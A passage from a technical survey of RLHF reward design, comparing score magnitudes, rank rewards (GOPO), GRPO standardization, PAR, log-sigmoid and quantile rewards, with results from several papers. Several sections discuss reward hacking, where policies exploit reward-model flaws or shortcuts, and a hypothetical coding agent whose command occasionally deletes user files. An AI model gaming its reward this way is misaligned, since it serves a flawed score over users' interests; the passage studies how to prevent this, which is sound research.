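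Real tasks need not look like that, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has, so we can't use the bound to estimate the loss in a real training run. But it does mean that collecting more comparisons can't guarantee a good result.

Zhao and colleagues suggest backtracking, where a model goes back over its work and corrects it, as a real counterpart to strategy C. They took 50 questions in mathematics and reasoning and picked two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human labeler, preferred the direct answer in most cases. Labels like these would discourage a habit that helps on harder questions. However, both answers in every pair were correct, so the comparison leaves out the cases where backtracking helps, and they didn't train a model on the labels.

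Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply a similar analysis to users who disagree. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A user with utilities u between 0 and 1 prefers x to y with probability σ(c · (u(x) − u(y))), where a larger c means more consistent choices. If each user gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about c/2. At c = 5, the trained policy may therefore deliver only about 40% of the highest achievable average utility.

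Fitting a single reward model does worse. Its distortion is at least about c, and can grow exponentially in c when KL divergence is limited. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head votes, achieves the c/2 minimum. It uses win rates and fits no scores, so the best method in this analysis doesn't use a reward model's magnitudes.

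In theory, a small amount of numerical feedback can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed constant, and the number of numerical ratings it needs grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. The practical difficulty is getting ratings that are comparable across prompts.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a technique from experimental economics, asking labelers to state their willingness to pay, the amount they would give to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, a proportion that isn't guaranteed to hold between ratings of 5 and 1.

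Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses from the Chatbot Arena website and an Anthropic dataset, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, to allow for people who name high figures for everything. One pair with a high price, 6.34, paired a full answer about data structures with a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a low price, 0.13, contained two accurate definitions of "nuclear family", one more formal than the other.

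They then changed DPO to use the prices. DPO treats β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward of response y, where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets how strongly training resists drift. Write h for the difference in this quantity between the preferred response and the other one. The two losses are

DPO: −log σ(h)

Cardinal DPO (CDPO): (h − w)²

where w is the price. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the improvement is worth. CDPO's loss is lowest when h equals w, so a trivial improvement creates little pressure and a valuable one creates a lot. Other researchers build preference strength into the reward model's loss instead, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does with graded labels.

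The most direct test involved no language model training. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge which model was better overall. The same labelers compared and priced the responses to each prompt, and each method then chose how much weight to give each model. CDPO gave more weight to the better model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16, counting both as right when the labeler was indifferent. This is good evidence that prices contain information about trade-offs that comparisons lack, although people who have just priced the responses may be inclined to give an overall verdict that matches their prices.

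A full training run used an existing reward model in place of the labelers to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. CDPO was trained on the exact difference between two scores, and DPO on only the sign of that difference. CDPO's average gain in reward was about 50% larger, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its lead was largest on pairs with a wide gap in scores. But the magnitudes contained no noise, and the reward model that supplied them also graded the results. The two methods also use losses with different shapes. Running the squared loss with the same w for every pair would have separated the effect of the loss's shape from the effect of the magnitudes.

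The last experiment used the same training procedure with the human prices. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each model favoured the response people preferred, and each model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
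| Pairs with a difference in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO is hardly better overall. It does better on pairs that matter more and worse on style, which is the trade-off its weighting favors. The Arena-Hard gain is large in relative terms, but both models lose nearly every comparison, and several of the other figures are close to chance.

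Labelers didn't have to pay the prices they stated, so they may have named higher figures than they would actually spend. Using money to measure value also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to a labeler regardless of how much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum aimed to serve one developer's preferences, so their theory provides no way to combine the prices of people who value different things.

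### Rare but severe failures

Magnitude also matters when the same response can turn out well or badly. Suppose response A always scores 5, and response B scores 6 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise. B could be a command that usually saves a coding agent some time but occasionally deletes the user's files. B wins 90% of comparisons, but its average score is −4.6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the outcomes would rate B higher than A by log 9, about 2.2. The problem comes from comparing one outcome at a time, since people who knew the risk in advance could still prefer A.

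The table is for a group of eight responses, four A and four B. Each entry is the total advantage of the four B responses, and the A responses have the same total with the opposite sign. In the rank column, tied responses each get the average of the values GOPO assigns to their places.

| Failures among the four B responses | Probability | Centred | Standardized (GRPO) | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
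| None | 66% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| One | 29% | −51.0 | −1.5 | 2.3 |
| Two or more | 5% | −107.9 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| Average | | −19.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Only centring moves the policy towards A. The rank rule favours B because it penalises a disaster no more than any other last-place result. GRPO also favours B, because a disaster greatly increases the group's standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the penalty. GRPO does better with larger groups. In a group of 64 with equal numbers of A and B, there is a 97% chance of at least one disaster, and GRPO then favours A on average. The rank rule favours B at any group size. Clipping game scores to between −1 and 1, which was common in earlier reinforcement learning, similarly limits the penalty for large losses.

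GRPO is equivalent to a sign-only rule when the group has only two responses, the smallest possible number. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation in this case leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same effect in actual training. They trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, this reward is highest when a model states the true probability, but models trained with GRPO became badly overconfident.

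Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two responses predict 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their rewards are −0.36 and −0.11, so the 90% prediction's reward is 0.25 higher. If it doesn't, the rewards are −1.20 and −2.30, so the 90% prediction's reward is 1.10 lower. On average, the 70% prediction's reward is 0.15 higher. After standardization, though, the 90% prediction gets an advantage of 1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which averages to 0.4. GRPO therefore makes the 90% prediction more likely, even though its average reward is lower.

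For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of a prediction q when the true probability is p:

p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

Here r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) are the rewards if the event does or doesn't happen, and μ₁, σ₁ and μ₀, σ₀ are the means and standard deviations of the group's rewards in those two cases. As the policy's predictions gather above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁. Dividing by σ₀ reduces the penalty for overconfidence, so the predictions rise further and the reduction grows.

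GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation caused poor calibration in two experiments by Bereket and Leskovec. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO ended up predicting either 1% or 99%, the most extreme answers available. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Varying the clipping made almost no difference. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Removing the division cut the calibration error from 0.292 to 0.036. PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, reached 0.038.

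Accuracy was nearly the same with the division (67%) as without it (68%), so a benchmark that counts only right and wrong answers would not have shown the problem. A rank rule would cause the same problem. The prediction that gives the event the highest probability ranks first when the event happens and last when it doesn't, so ranking favours that prediction whenever the event is more likely than not.

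### The best of a bad group

A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the responses is good. With eight untied scores, GOPO makes four responses more likely even if all eight are wrong. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *CoRPO* that GRPO can also reinforce wrong answers when the evaluator gives graded scores. They call their rewards ordinal, but the update uses the sizes of the scores rather than their ranks.

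In one study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rate two candidate solutions to a problem, one right and one wrong. If the model rated the right solution higher, the reward was 1 or 0.5, depending on the margin. Otherwise it was −1 or −2. In one case the model favoured the wrong solution and got −1, but the group's mean reward was −1.125, so the mistake earned a positive advantage of 0.125. In a batch from early in training, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

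Reinforcing the mildest failure in a group may not be an error, since making it more likely at the expense of worse ones raises the average reward. Replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline would also leave the direction of the expected gradient unchanged, by the earlier proof for baselines. Any harm comes from updating on small samples, where a policy that has produced only failures becomes more likely to repeat one of them and less likely to produce something else.

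CoRPO uses the group mean as the baseline when the mean is above a correctness threshold, here 0, and otherwise uses the threshold. With this baseline, the mistaken response above gets −1. After training on coding problems, CoRPO averaged 61.7% on mathematics and 65.5% on coding, while GRPO averaged 60.2% and 67.1%. After training on mathematics, CoRPO scored 0.2 points higher than GRPO on coding and 1.5 points lower on mathematics. The test sets contained only 196 coding and 157 mathematics items, so these results are weak evidence that CoRPO generalizes better.

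Garg and colleagues also argue that GRPO overestimates advantages in about half of all groups, because the sample mean often falls below the policy's true average. By the same reasoning, GRPO underestimates them just as often. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that when a group contains both right and wrong answers, a right answer to a hard prompt gets too small an advantage on average, and a higher baseline would shrink that advantage further.

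Garg and colleagues also found that finer magnitudes didn't help. When they replaced a 10-point rating scale with the four-point one, average accuracy on the training task's test set rose from 37% to 56%, although the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 85% to 83%.

A model can also learn from weak responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two poor answers can improve a model that is already better than both. The RLHF Book's *from research to practice* gives an example with grade-school mathematics. A student model's score rose from 76.0% to 81.5% after DPO trained it to prefer answers from a model that scored 75.7% over answers from one that scored 44.4%. Its score fell to 70.3% when it was trained to imitate the better set of answers. Rewarding the best of a bad group can therefore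 be right, provided that the comparison moves the model towards better answers.

Keeping the gaps between a reward model's scores would not solve the problem that CoRPO addresses. CoRPO's threshold requires a meaningful zero, which a checker supplies but Bradley–Terry scores lack. The clipping that Niu and colleagues added to their rank rewards relies on a checker for the same reason. With ranks alone, the total reward in a group is fixed, and Gao and colleagues show that GRPO then trains the policy through a zero-sum tournament among its own responses.

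### Ordinal data and ranked scores

The two impossibility results and the work on distortion concern the labels that people provide. GOPO changes only the scores a reward model produces after it has been trained on those labels. A developer could therefore collect prices and then rank the resulting scores, or collect plain comparisons and keep the gaps between the fitted scores.

The proof about the two developers also applies to ranked scores, because reward functions that agree on order produce identical updates under a rank rule, even if they favour different models. The proof shows that these updates lose information about magnitude, but not that a particular reward model's magnitudes are accurate enough to be worth using.

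The results about human data partly support the advocates of ranking, because if comparisons don't reveal how much a prompt matters, a reward model trained on them hasn't learned it. Choi and colleagues could use Whitfill and Slocum's objections to the Bradley–Terry model as a reason to discard the gaps between its scores. The argument for magnitude is stronger when the numbers come from another source, such as a stated price, a measured outcome or a graded test. Niu and colleagues got small gains from ranking two reward models' scores on writing tasks, which fits this view.

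*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) offers some evidence from training, comparing two rewards for language models that reorder lists of items for users. The binary reward is 1 if the top item is correct and 0 otherwise, while the other is a graded score for the first five places. With 8 billion parameters, training on the graded reward led to a five-place score 0.045 higher than training on the binary one (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.077). With 1.7 billion parameters, the results were indistinguishable. The graded reward had an advantage because it was also the test measure. The binary reward ignores everything below first place, so it discards much of the order along with the magnitude.

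## The case for bounding or rescaling the magnitude

A developer can also keep the gaps between scores but compress the large ones. Sun and colleagues proved an error bound that supports this, because it is tight when people find two responses hard to choose between and loose when they strongly favor one. Proposals for compressing scores differ in what they compress and in whether the limit stays fixed as the policy improves.

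### The chance of beating a reference response

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference policy writes a response to each prompt, the reward model gives it a score r_ref, and a response from the current policy with score r then earns

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. By default PAR averages over ten reference responses, but a single one worked about as well.

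Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. Training starts from the reference policy, so the difference r − r_ref starts near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. The slope falls to 0.10 at a difference of 2 and to 0.02 at a difference of 4.

If the reference response scores 1.2, the earlier group with scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.0 gets PAR rewards of 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.99. Had the best response scored 60 instead of 6, its PAR reward would have been less than 0.01 higher. The best response still gets a much higher reward than the others, whereas a rank rule would not reflect the size of that gap. In the group with scores from 1.00 to 1.04, the PAR rewards differ by at most 0.01, so near-ties have little influence on the policy, unlike under GRPO or a rank rule.

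Fu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that bounding rewards helps PPO's value network, the second network that predicts the baseline. This network learns to predict the return, the sum of the rewards from the current token onwards, discounted by a factor γ per token. Large rewards make returns vary widely, so the network predicts them poorly and the advantages become erratic. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

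That guarantee is very weak in practice because the experiments used γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million. PAR gives its reward only at the last token, so if the KL penalties are negligible, the return lies between 0 and 1, which gives a tighter bound of 0.25 on its variance. This tighter bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1, so it is a reason to limit the reward but not to use the sigmoid in particular.

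### PAR against other ways of shaping rewards

Fu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates are adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no change from that earlier model.

| Reward | Calculation | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
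| Unshaped | r | 0.1% |
| Mean-std | (r − running mean) / running standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Clipped | r, kept within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of reference scores) | 47.6% |
| Min-max | (r − running minimum) / (running maximum − running minimum) | 67.0% |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref), averaged over ten reference responses | 70.8% |

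The failure of clipping is not clear evidence against limits, because its limits followed the running mean and rose as the policy found responses with higher scores. In a separate run, a fixed ceiling on the raw reward did reduce reward hacking. Mean-std scaling has no ceiling. Min-max scaling compresses later rewards once training has produced an extreme score, and it did nearly as well as PAR, but its win rate fell during a second pass over the data while PAR's stayed high.

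The near-zero results also reflect a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. In another experiment, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of the unshaped reward. The table also uses the policy from the end of the pass, long after the unshaped run had deteriorated. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact point at which the developer stops training matters less.

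They also checked whether the reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts. The two agreed well up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4, and less well above that. This directly supports distrusting large scores. But the sigmoid's slope at that point is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum, so PAR still rewards the policy for moving into the unreliable range. It removes nearly all the incentive only at leads of 4 or more.

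### Why the benefit shrinks under GRPO

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and unshaped rewards on a dialogue dataset, using four base models. Under PPO, the unshaped reward led to reward hacking on three of them, and on Gemma2-9B the win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented the hacking. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. GPT-5-nano judged these runs. On a sample of 200 comparisons, it gave the PAR policy a win rate of 68.5%, close to the 70.0% and 71.5% given by two of the researchers.

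Under GRPO, PAR made much less difference. With Llama 3.1 8B, the unshaped win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while PAR's ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward ended higher, at 0.84 to PAR's 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO having no value network for large rewards to destabilize.

Another possible explanation is that GRPO's standardization already caps advantages, at 2 for the groups of five in their setup. If GRPO standardizes the PAR rewards from the example, the advantages are −0.68, −0.56, −0.43, −0.31 and 1.98, compared with −0.58, −0.53, −0.47, −0.42 and 2.00 for the raw scores. The sigmoid separates the four ordinary responses slightly more and leaves the top one almost unchanged. For the group of near-ties, dividing by the standard deviation completely undoes the sigmoid's compression.

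A developer can also limit the update itself. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, and clip the product to between −α and α. A token outside those limits contributes no gradient, so the method drops extreme updates instead of shrinking them. It raised the best accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 over GRPO.

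Those experiments used a program to check answers, so they don't test whether a reward model's large scores should be distrusted. The limit also has little to do with reward size under GRPO. The Qwen3 runs used groups of four and α = 2. An advantage in a group of four cannot exceed 1.73, so a token reaches the limit only after its probability has risen by at least 15%.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

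Several of these proposals rest on a formula for the policy that training would reach if it could optimize perfectly. For each prompt x, the aim is to maximize

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the normalizer, is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses and makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J gives

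J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens only if π equals π*.

The reward is inside an exponential, so large gaps between rewards have enormous effects. At β = 0.1, a gap of 4.7, like the one between the two best responses in the example, multiplies the odds of the better one by more than 10²⁰. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect, because it multiplies every exponential and Z by the same factor.

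Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid reward in the table from this formula. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they want the trained policy to produce what the reference policy produces when its response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y | x) times the probability that y is good. Matching this to π* with β = 1 gives

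reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training increases the odds of the second over the first by a factor of 10, although people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 1.01.

PAR gives about the same factor here, but the two rewards differ on bad responses. If one response beats the reference 1% of the time and another 0.1%, the log-sigmoid reward keeps the factor of 10, while PAR reduces it to 1.01. The difference matters for rare disasters, as in the earlier example, where response A always scored 5 and response B scored 6 nine times in ten and −100 otherwise. Against a reference score of 5, PAR gives A an average reward of 0.50 and B 0.66, so the dangerous response gets the higher reward, as it did under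 the rank rule. The log-sigmoid averages are −0.69 for A and −10.8 for B, so A gets the higher reward.

The log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit, so the variance argument for PAR does not cover it, and it did worse than PAR in Fu and colleagues' comparison. In the original experiments, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness or harmlessness, using a range of KL penalties. The transformed reward outperformed raw scores at every level of KL divergence. It also produced fewer answers that relied on known shortcuts, such as formatting everything as a list or telling the user to consult a professional. Neither half of the transform helped alone. Subtracting the reference score leaves π* unchanged, and a log-sigmoid without that subtraction depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

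### Ranking against the reference policy

A quantile reward is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that a response equals or beats:

q(x, y) = share of responses y′ from π_ref with r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)

A response that scores higher than 90% of a fixed population of responses gets 0.9, regardless of the margin. This is a rank rule, but it ranks each response against that population instead of the current group.

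Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use it to solve a practical problem with π*. For raw rewards, Z depends heavily on rare responses with very high scores. They calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate of Z would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles avoid the estimate. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model. The normalizer is therefore the same for every prompt:

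Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The best possible response has q = 1, and its probability grows by a factor of exp(10)/2,203, or almost exactly 10. A response gains probability only if exp(10q) exceeds 2,203, which requires q above 0.77. The other 77% of the reference policy's responses become less likely.

Since π*/π_ref = exp(q/β)/Z, the KL divergence is the trained policy's average quantile divided by β, minus log Z. The average quantile is 0.90, so the divergence is 9.0 − 7.7, or about 1.3 nats. The table gives the results for other values of β.

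| β | Largest gain in probability | Share of reference responses that gain | Average quantile after training | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 46% | 0.58 | 0.04 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 23% | 0.90 | 1.3 nats |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 4.6% | 0.99 | 3.6 nats |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 0.7% | 0.999 | 5.9 nats |

The limit on how much more likely a single response can become also applies to any set of responses. If the reference policy exploits some flaw in the reward model once in 10,000 responses, the ideal policy under the quantile reward at β = 0.1 exploits it at most once in 1,000, however high the reward model scores it. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1 is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose almost all reference responses earn a PAR reward of 0.5, and a very rare one earns 1. At β = 0.1, the rare one becomes about 148 times more likely. The quantile reward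 prevents such a large increase because a fixed share of reference responses always has a high quantile, and these also become more likely, which leaves less probability for the rare one.

The guarantee applies to the ideal policy, and it weakens as β falls. Matrenok and colleagues got their best results in general chat at β = 0.0003, where the limit is above 3,000. They also found that with a small β, performance improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply.

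Knowing Z lets QRPO learn from one response at a time. DPO needs pairs, because Z cancels when it compares two responses to the same prompt. QRPO instead minimizes

(q − β log Z − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))²

which moves each response's probability towards its value under π*. The experiments compared QRPO with DPO, which used only which response in a pair scored higher, and with REBEL, which used the raw difference between the two scores. The first four rows show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the share of test cases passed on programming problems.

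| Model and training data | DPO (order) | REBEL (raw gap) | QRPO (quantile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

The raw gaps never gave a clear advantage over order alone, and QRPO matched or beat both. However, the quantiles in the chat experiments were coarse. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated them from a single reference response, so each quantile was either 0 or 1, making the signal sign-only with the reference response as the threshold. On UltraFeedback, it used three reference responses, which allow only four values. QRPO's lead over DPO on Magpie-Air therefore can't come from finer information about quality. It may come from learning from single responses rather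 than pairs, or from the squared loss, whose gradient falls to zero when a response reaches its target.

Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy. It made little difference when a stronger model had written the training responses, because most of those already scored near the top of the reference distribution.

### Quantiles as win rates

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same reward, counting a tie as half a win. The average quantile of a policy's responses is then its win rate against the reference policy, so this reward suits a developer who wants to maximize that win rate. They estimated each quantile from 100 reference responses, enough to keep the error below 0.14 for every response to a given prompt with 95% probability. With a PaLM 2 model and PPO, the quantile reward gave a better trade-off between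 win rate and KL divergence than several established methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a similar one on summarization. It performed about as well as GRPO without needing several responses from the current policy for each prompt.

Balashankar and colleagues call reward models miscalibrated because their scores do not rise in proportion to their quantiles, and the mismatch varies from prompt to prompt. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because accurate scores would have the same mismatch if most responses to a prompt were about equally good and a few were terrible.

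For the same reason, quantiles have the weaknesses of ranks described in the previous section. Every prompt gets the same 1.3 nats of change at β = 0.1, even if its responses hardly differ in quality. If the reference policy used the three strategies in the voting example equally often, the quantile reward would favour A over C, as the Borda count did.

A developer can restore some spacing by applying a function to the quantile. This changes Z, which is still the same for every prompt and easy to calculate. For models that must withstand repeated attempts to elicit a harmful answer, Balashankar and colleagues used −exp(−10q), which spaces the worst responses furthest apart. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses log q, which trains the policy to imitate the best of N responses from the reference policy. Such functions can give all bottom-ranked responses a very low reward, but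 because they fix the same spacing in advance for every prompt, a bottom-ranked response gets the same reward whether it is slightly worse than the others or disastrous.

### Fixed and moving yardsticks

Quantile rewards lose information once the policy scores well above the reference policy. If a response beats 99% of reference responses, its reward can rise by at most 0.01, and when the quantile is estimated from 20 reference samples, the reward will usually be at its maximum already. PAR levels off in the same way. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest periodically replacing the reference policy with the trained one.

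GOPO ranks responses within the current policy's own group. Those ranks always cover the full range, so the pressure to improve never fades. However, they don't show how much the policy has improved. The average quantile against a fixed reference does show this, rising from 0.5 towards 0.9 at β = 0.1.

The same formula gives an estimate of how much further a moving yardstick takes the policy. Suppose groups are large, ranks run from 0 to 1, and the KL penalty still measures drift from the original reference policy. Training comes to rest when

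π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(rank of y among π's own responses / β)

Solving this for β = 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 2.7 nats, about twice the 1.3 nats for the fixed yardstick. The best response becomes about 2,200 times more likely, compared with 10 times under the fixed yardstick, yet both policies beat a reference response 90% of the time. The extra divergence under the moving yardstick comes from favoring some responses over others when nearly all of them beat the reference policy's usual output. That is worthwhile if the reward model can still order these responses correctly, but risky if their high scores come from flaws in the reward model.

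When Sessa and colleagues trained a model on a summarization task, rewards levelled off if the reference policy stayed fixed. If they replaced it with the current policy every 1,000 steps, both rewards and divergence from the original model kept rising. Reward and divergence traded off at about the same rate in both cases, so updating the reference increased reward by letting the policy move further from the original model. It also removed the built-in limit on that movement. Learning to imitate the better of two responses can at most double a response's probability, but ten rounds, each starting from the last, can multiply it by 1,024.

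## Whether evaluators err in the size of scores or in their order

Statisticians have long chosen between using measurements as they are and keeping only their ranks or signs. Using ranks loses little precision when errors are roughly normally distributed, and can improve precision greatly when a few errors are huge. Whether the same holds for rewards depends on the kinds of errors an evaluator makes, because ranking removes some and enlarges others.

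### What ranks and signs cost

The classic problem is to decide whether a set of differences, such as patients' changes after a treatment, centres on zero. A mean-based test uses the differences themselves. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test ranks them by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones, while the sign test only counts how many are positive. The efficiency of one test relative to another is the ratio of the sample sizes they need to detect the same small shift.

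For normally distributed data, the rank-based Wilcoxon test has an efficiency of 3/π (about 0.955) relative to the mean-based test, so it wastes about one observation in 22. The sign test has an efficiency of 2/π (about 0.637) and wastes about one in three. Vovk and Wang (2022) derive the same efficiencies for a newer family of tests in *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry*.

The loss from using ranks is also limited for other distributions. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864, so it never wastes more than 13.6% of the observations. Its efficiency gains have no upper limit when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common, as Hallin, Swan and Verdebout (2013) explain in *On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π Result"*.

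Charles Darwin's measurements of maize show how discarding the size of differences can help. The cross-fertilized plant was taller than the self-fertilized one in 13 of 15 pairs, but in the other two the self-fertilized plant was taller by about 8 and 6 inches. Vovk and Wang report a one-sided p-value of 2.6% for a test that uses the sizes and 0.4% for the sign test. The sign test gives stronger evidence because it counts a large exception the same as a small one. Ignoring size would improve a reward only if the large failures were flukes.

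The spacing of the ranks matters too. The Wilcoxon test uses equally spaced ranks, as GOPO does. They can instead be spaced like draws from a normal distribution, which for eight responses gives roughly ±0.14, ±0.43, ±0.76 and ±1.22. Hallin and colleagues cite a 1958 proof that a test with this spacing is never less efficient than the mean-based test. Under very heavy tails, however, equal spacing can be up to 1.91 times as efficient as normal spacing.

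Another measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the largest share of observations that can take arbitrary values without moving an estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0% for the mean, 50% for the median and 29.3% for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which is the median of all pairwise averages and corresponds to the Wilcoxon test. Formulas derived in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) imply that, in a group of eight, the median tolerates three arbitrary scores, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator two and the mean none.

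As in the earlier example with a score of 60, one extreme score can nearly erase the differences among the other responses' GRPO advantages. Under GOPO, it moves each of the others by at most one place in the ranking. Under both methods, the response with the wrong score still gets the largest advantage in the group.

### From tests to gradients

A simple model links these efficiencies to policy updates. Suppose a response's gradient in some direction is a small multiple of its score plus variation unrelated to the score. Training estimates the average of advantage times gradient. If we replace the scores with ranks on the same overall scale, the noise in that estimate stays the same, but the signal is multiplied by the correlation between score and rank.

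*Further Examples Related to Correlations Between Variables and Ranks* (Zhang, 2021) gives the correlation between a normal score and its rank as √(3/π), about 0.977. The correlation between a normal score and its sign is √(2/π), about 0.798. The squares of these correlations are the efficiencies above, so ranks need about 5% more samples than scores, and signs need 57% more. In groups of eight normal scores, the advantages from GRPO and GOPO have an average correlation of about 0.95. The two methods therefore make similar updates, which may partly explain why Choi and colleagues found only small differences between them.

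The correlation is lower for skewed scores. Zhang calculates 0.866 for an exponential distribution and 0.58 for one with a longer tail. These figures measure how much ranking changes the scores, but not whether the change is an improvement.

This is the main reason tests of location are only an analogy. In a test, every observation measures the same shift plus an error, so a value far from the rest is suspect. In a group of responses, the scores also differ because the responses do, and the best one may really be far better. The data in these tests are also usually symmetric, so the mean equals the median and both methods estimate the same thing. In training, ranking changes the goal from average reward to the chance of beating other responses. A response's gradient also need not vary in proportion to its score. If a behaviour appears only in rare disasters, as in the earlier example of the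 coding agent, ranks can lose far more than 5% of the signal.

### When noise decides the order

Ranks work badly when responses are close in quality. If each score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has noise of √2 σ, and

P(wrong order) = Φ(−true gap / (√2 σ))

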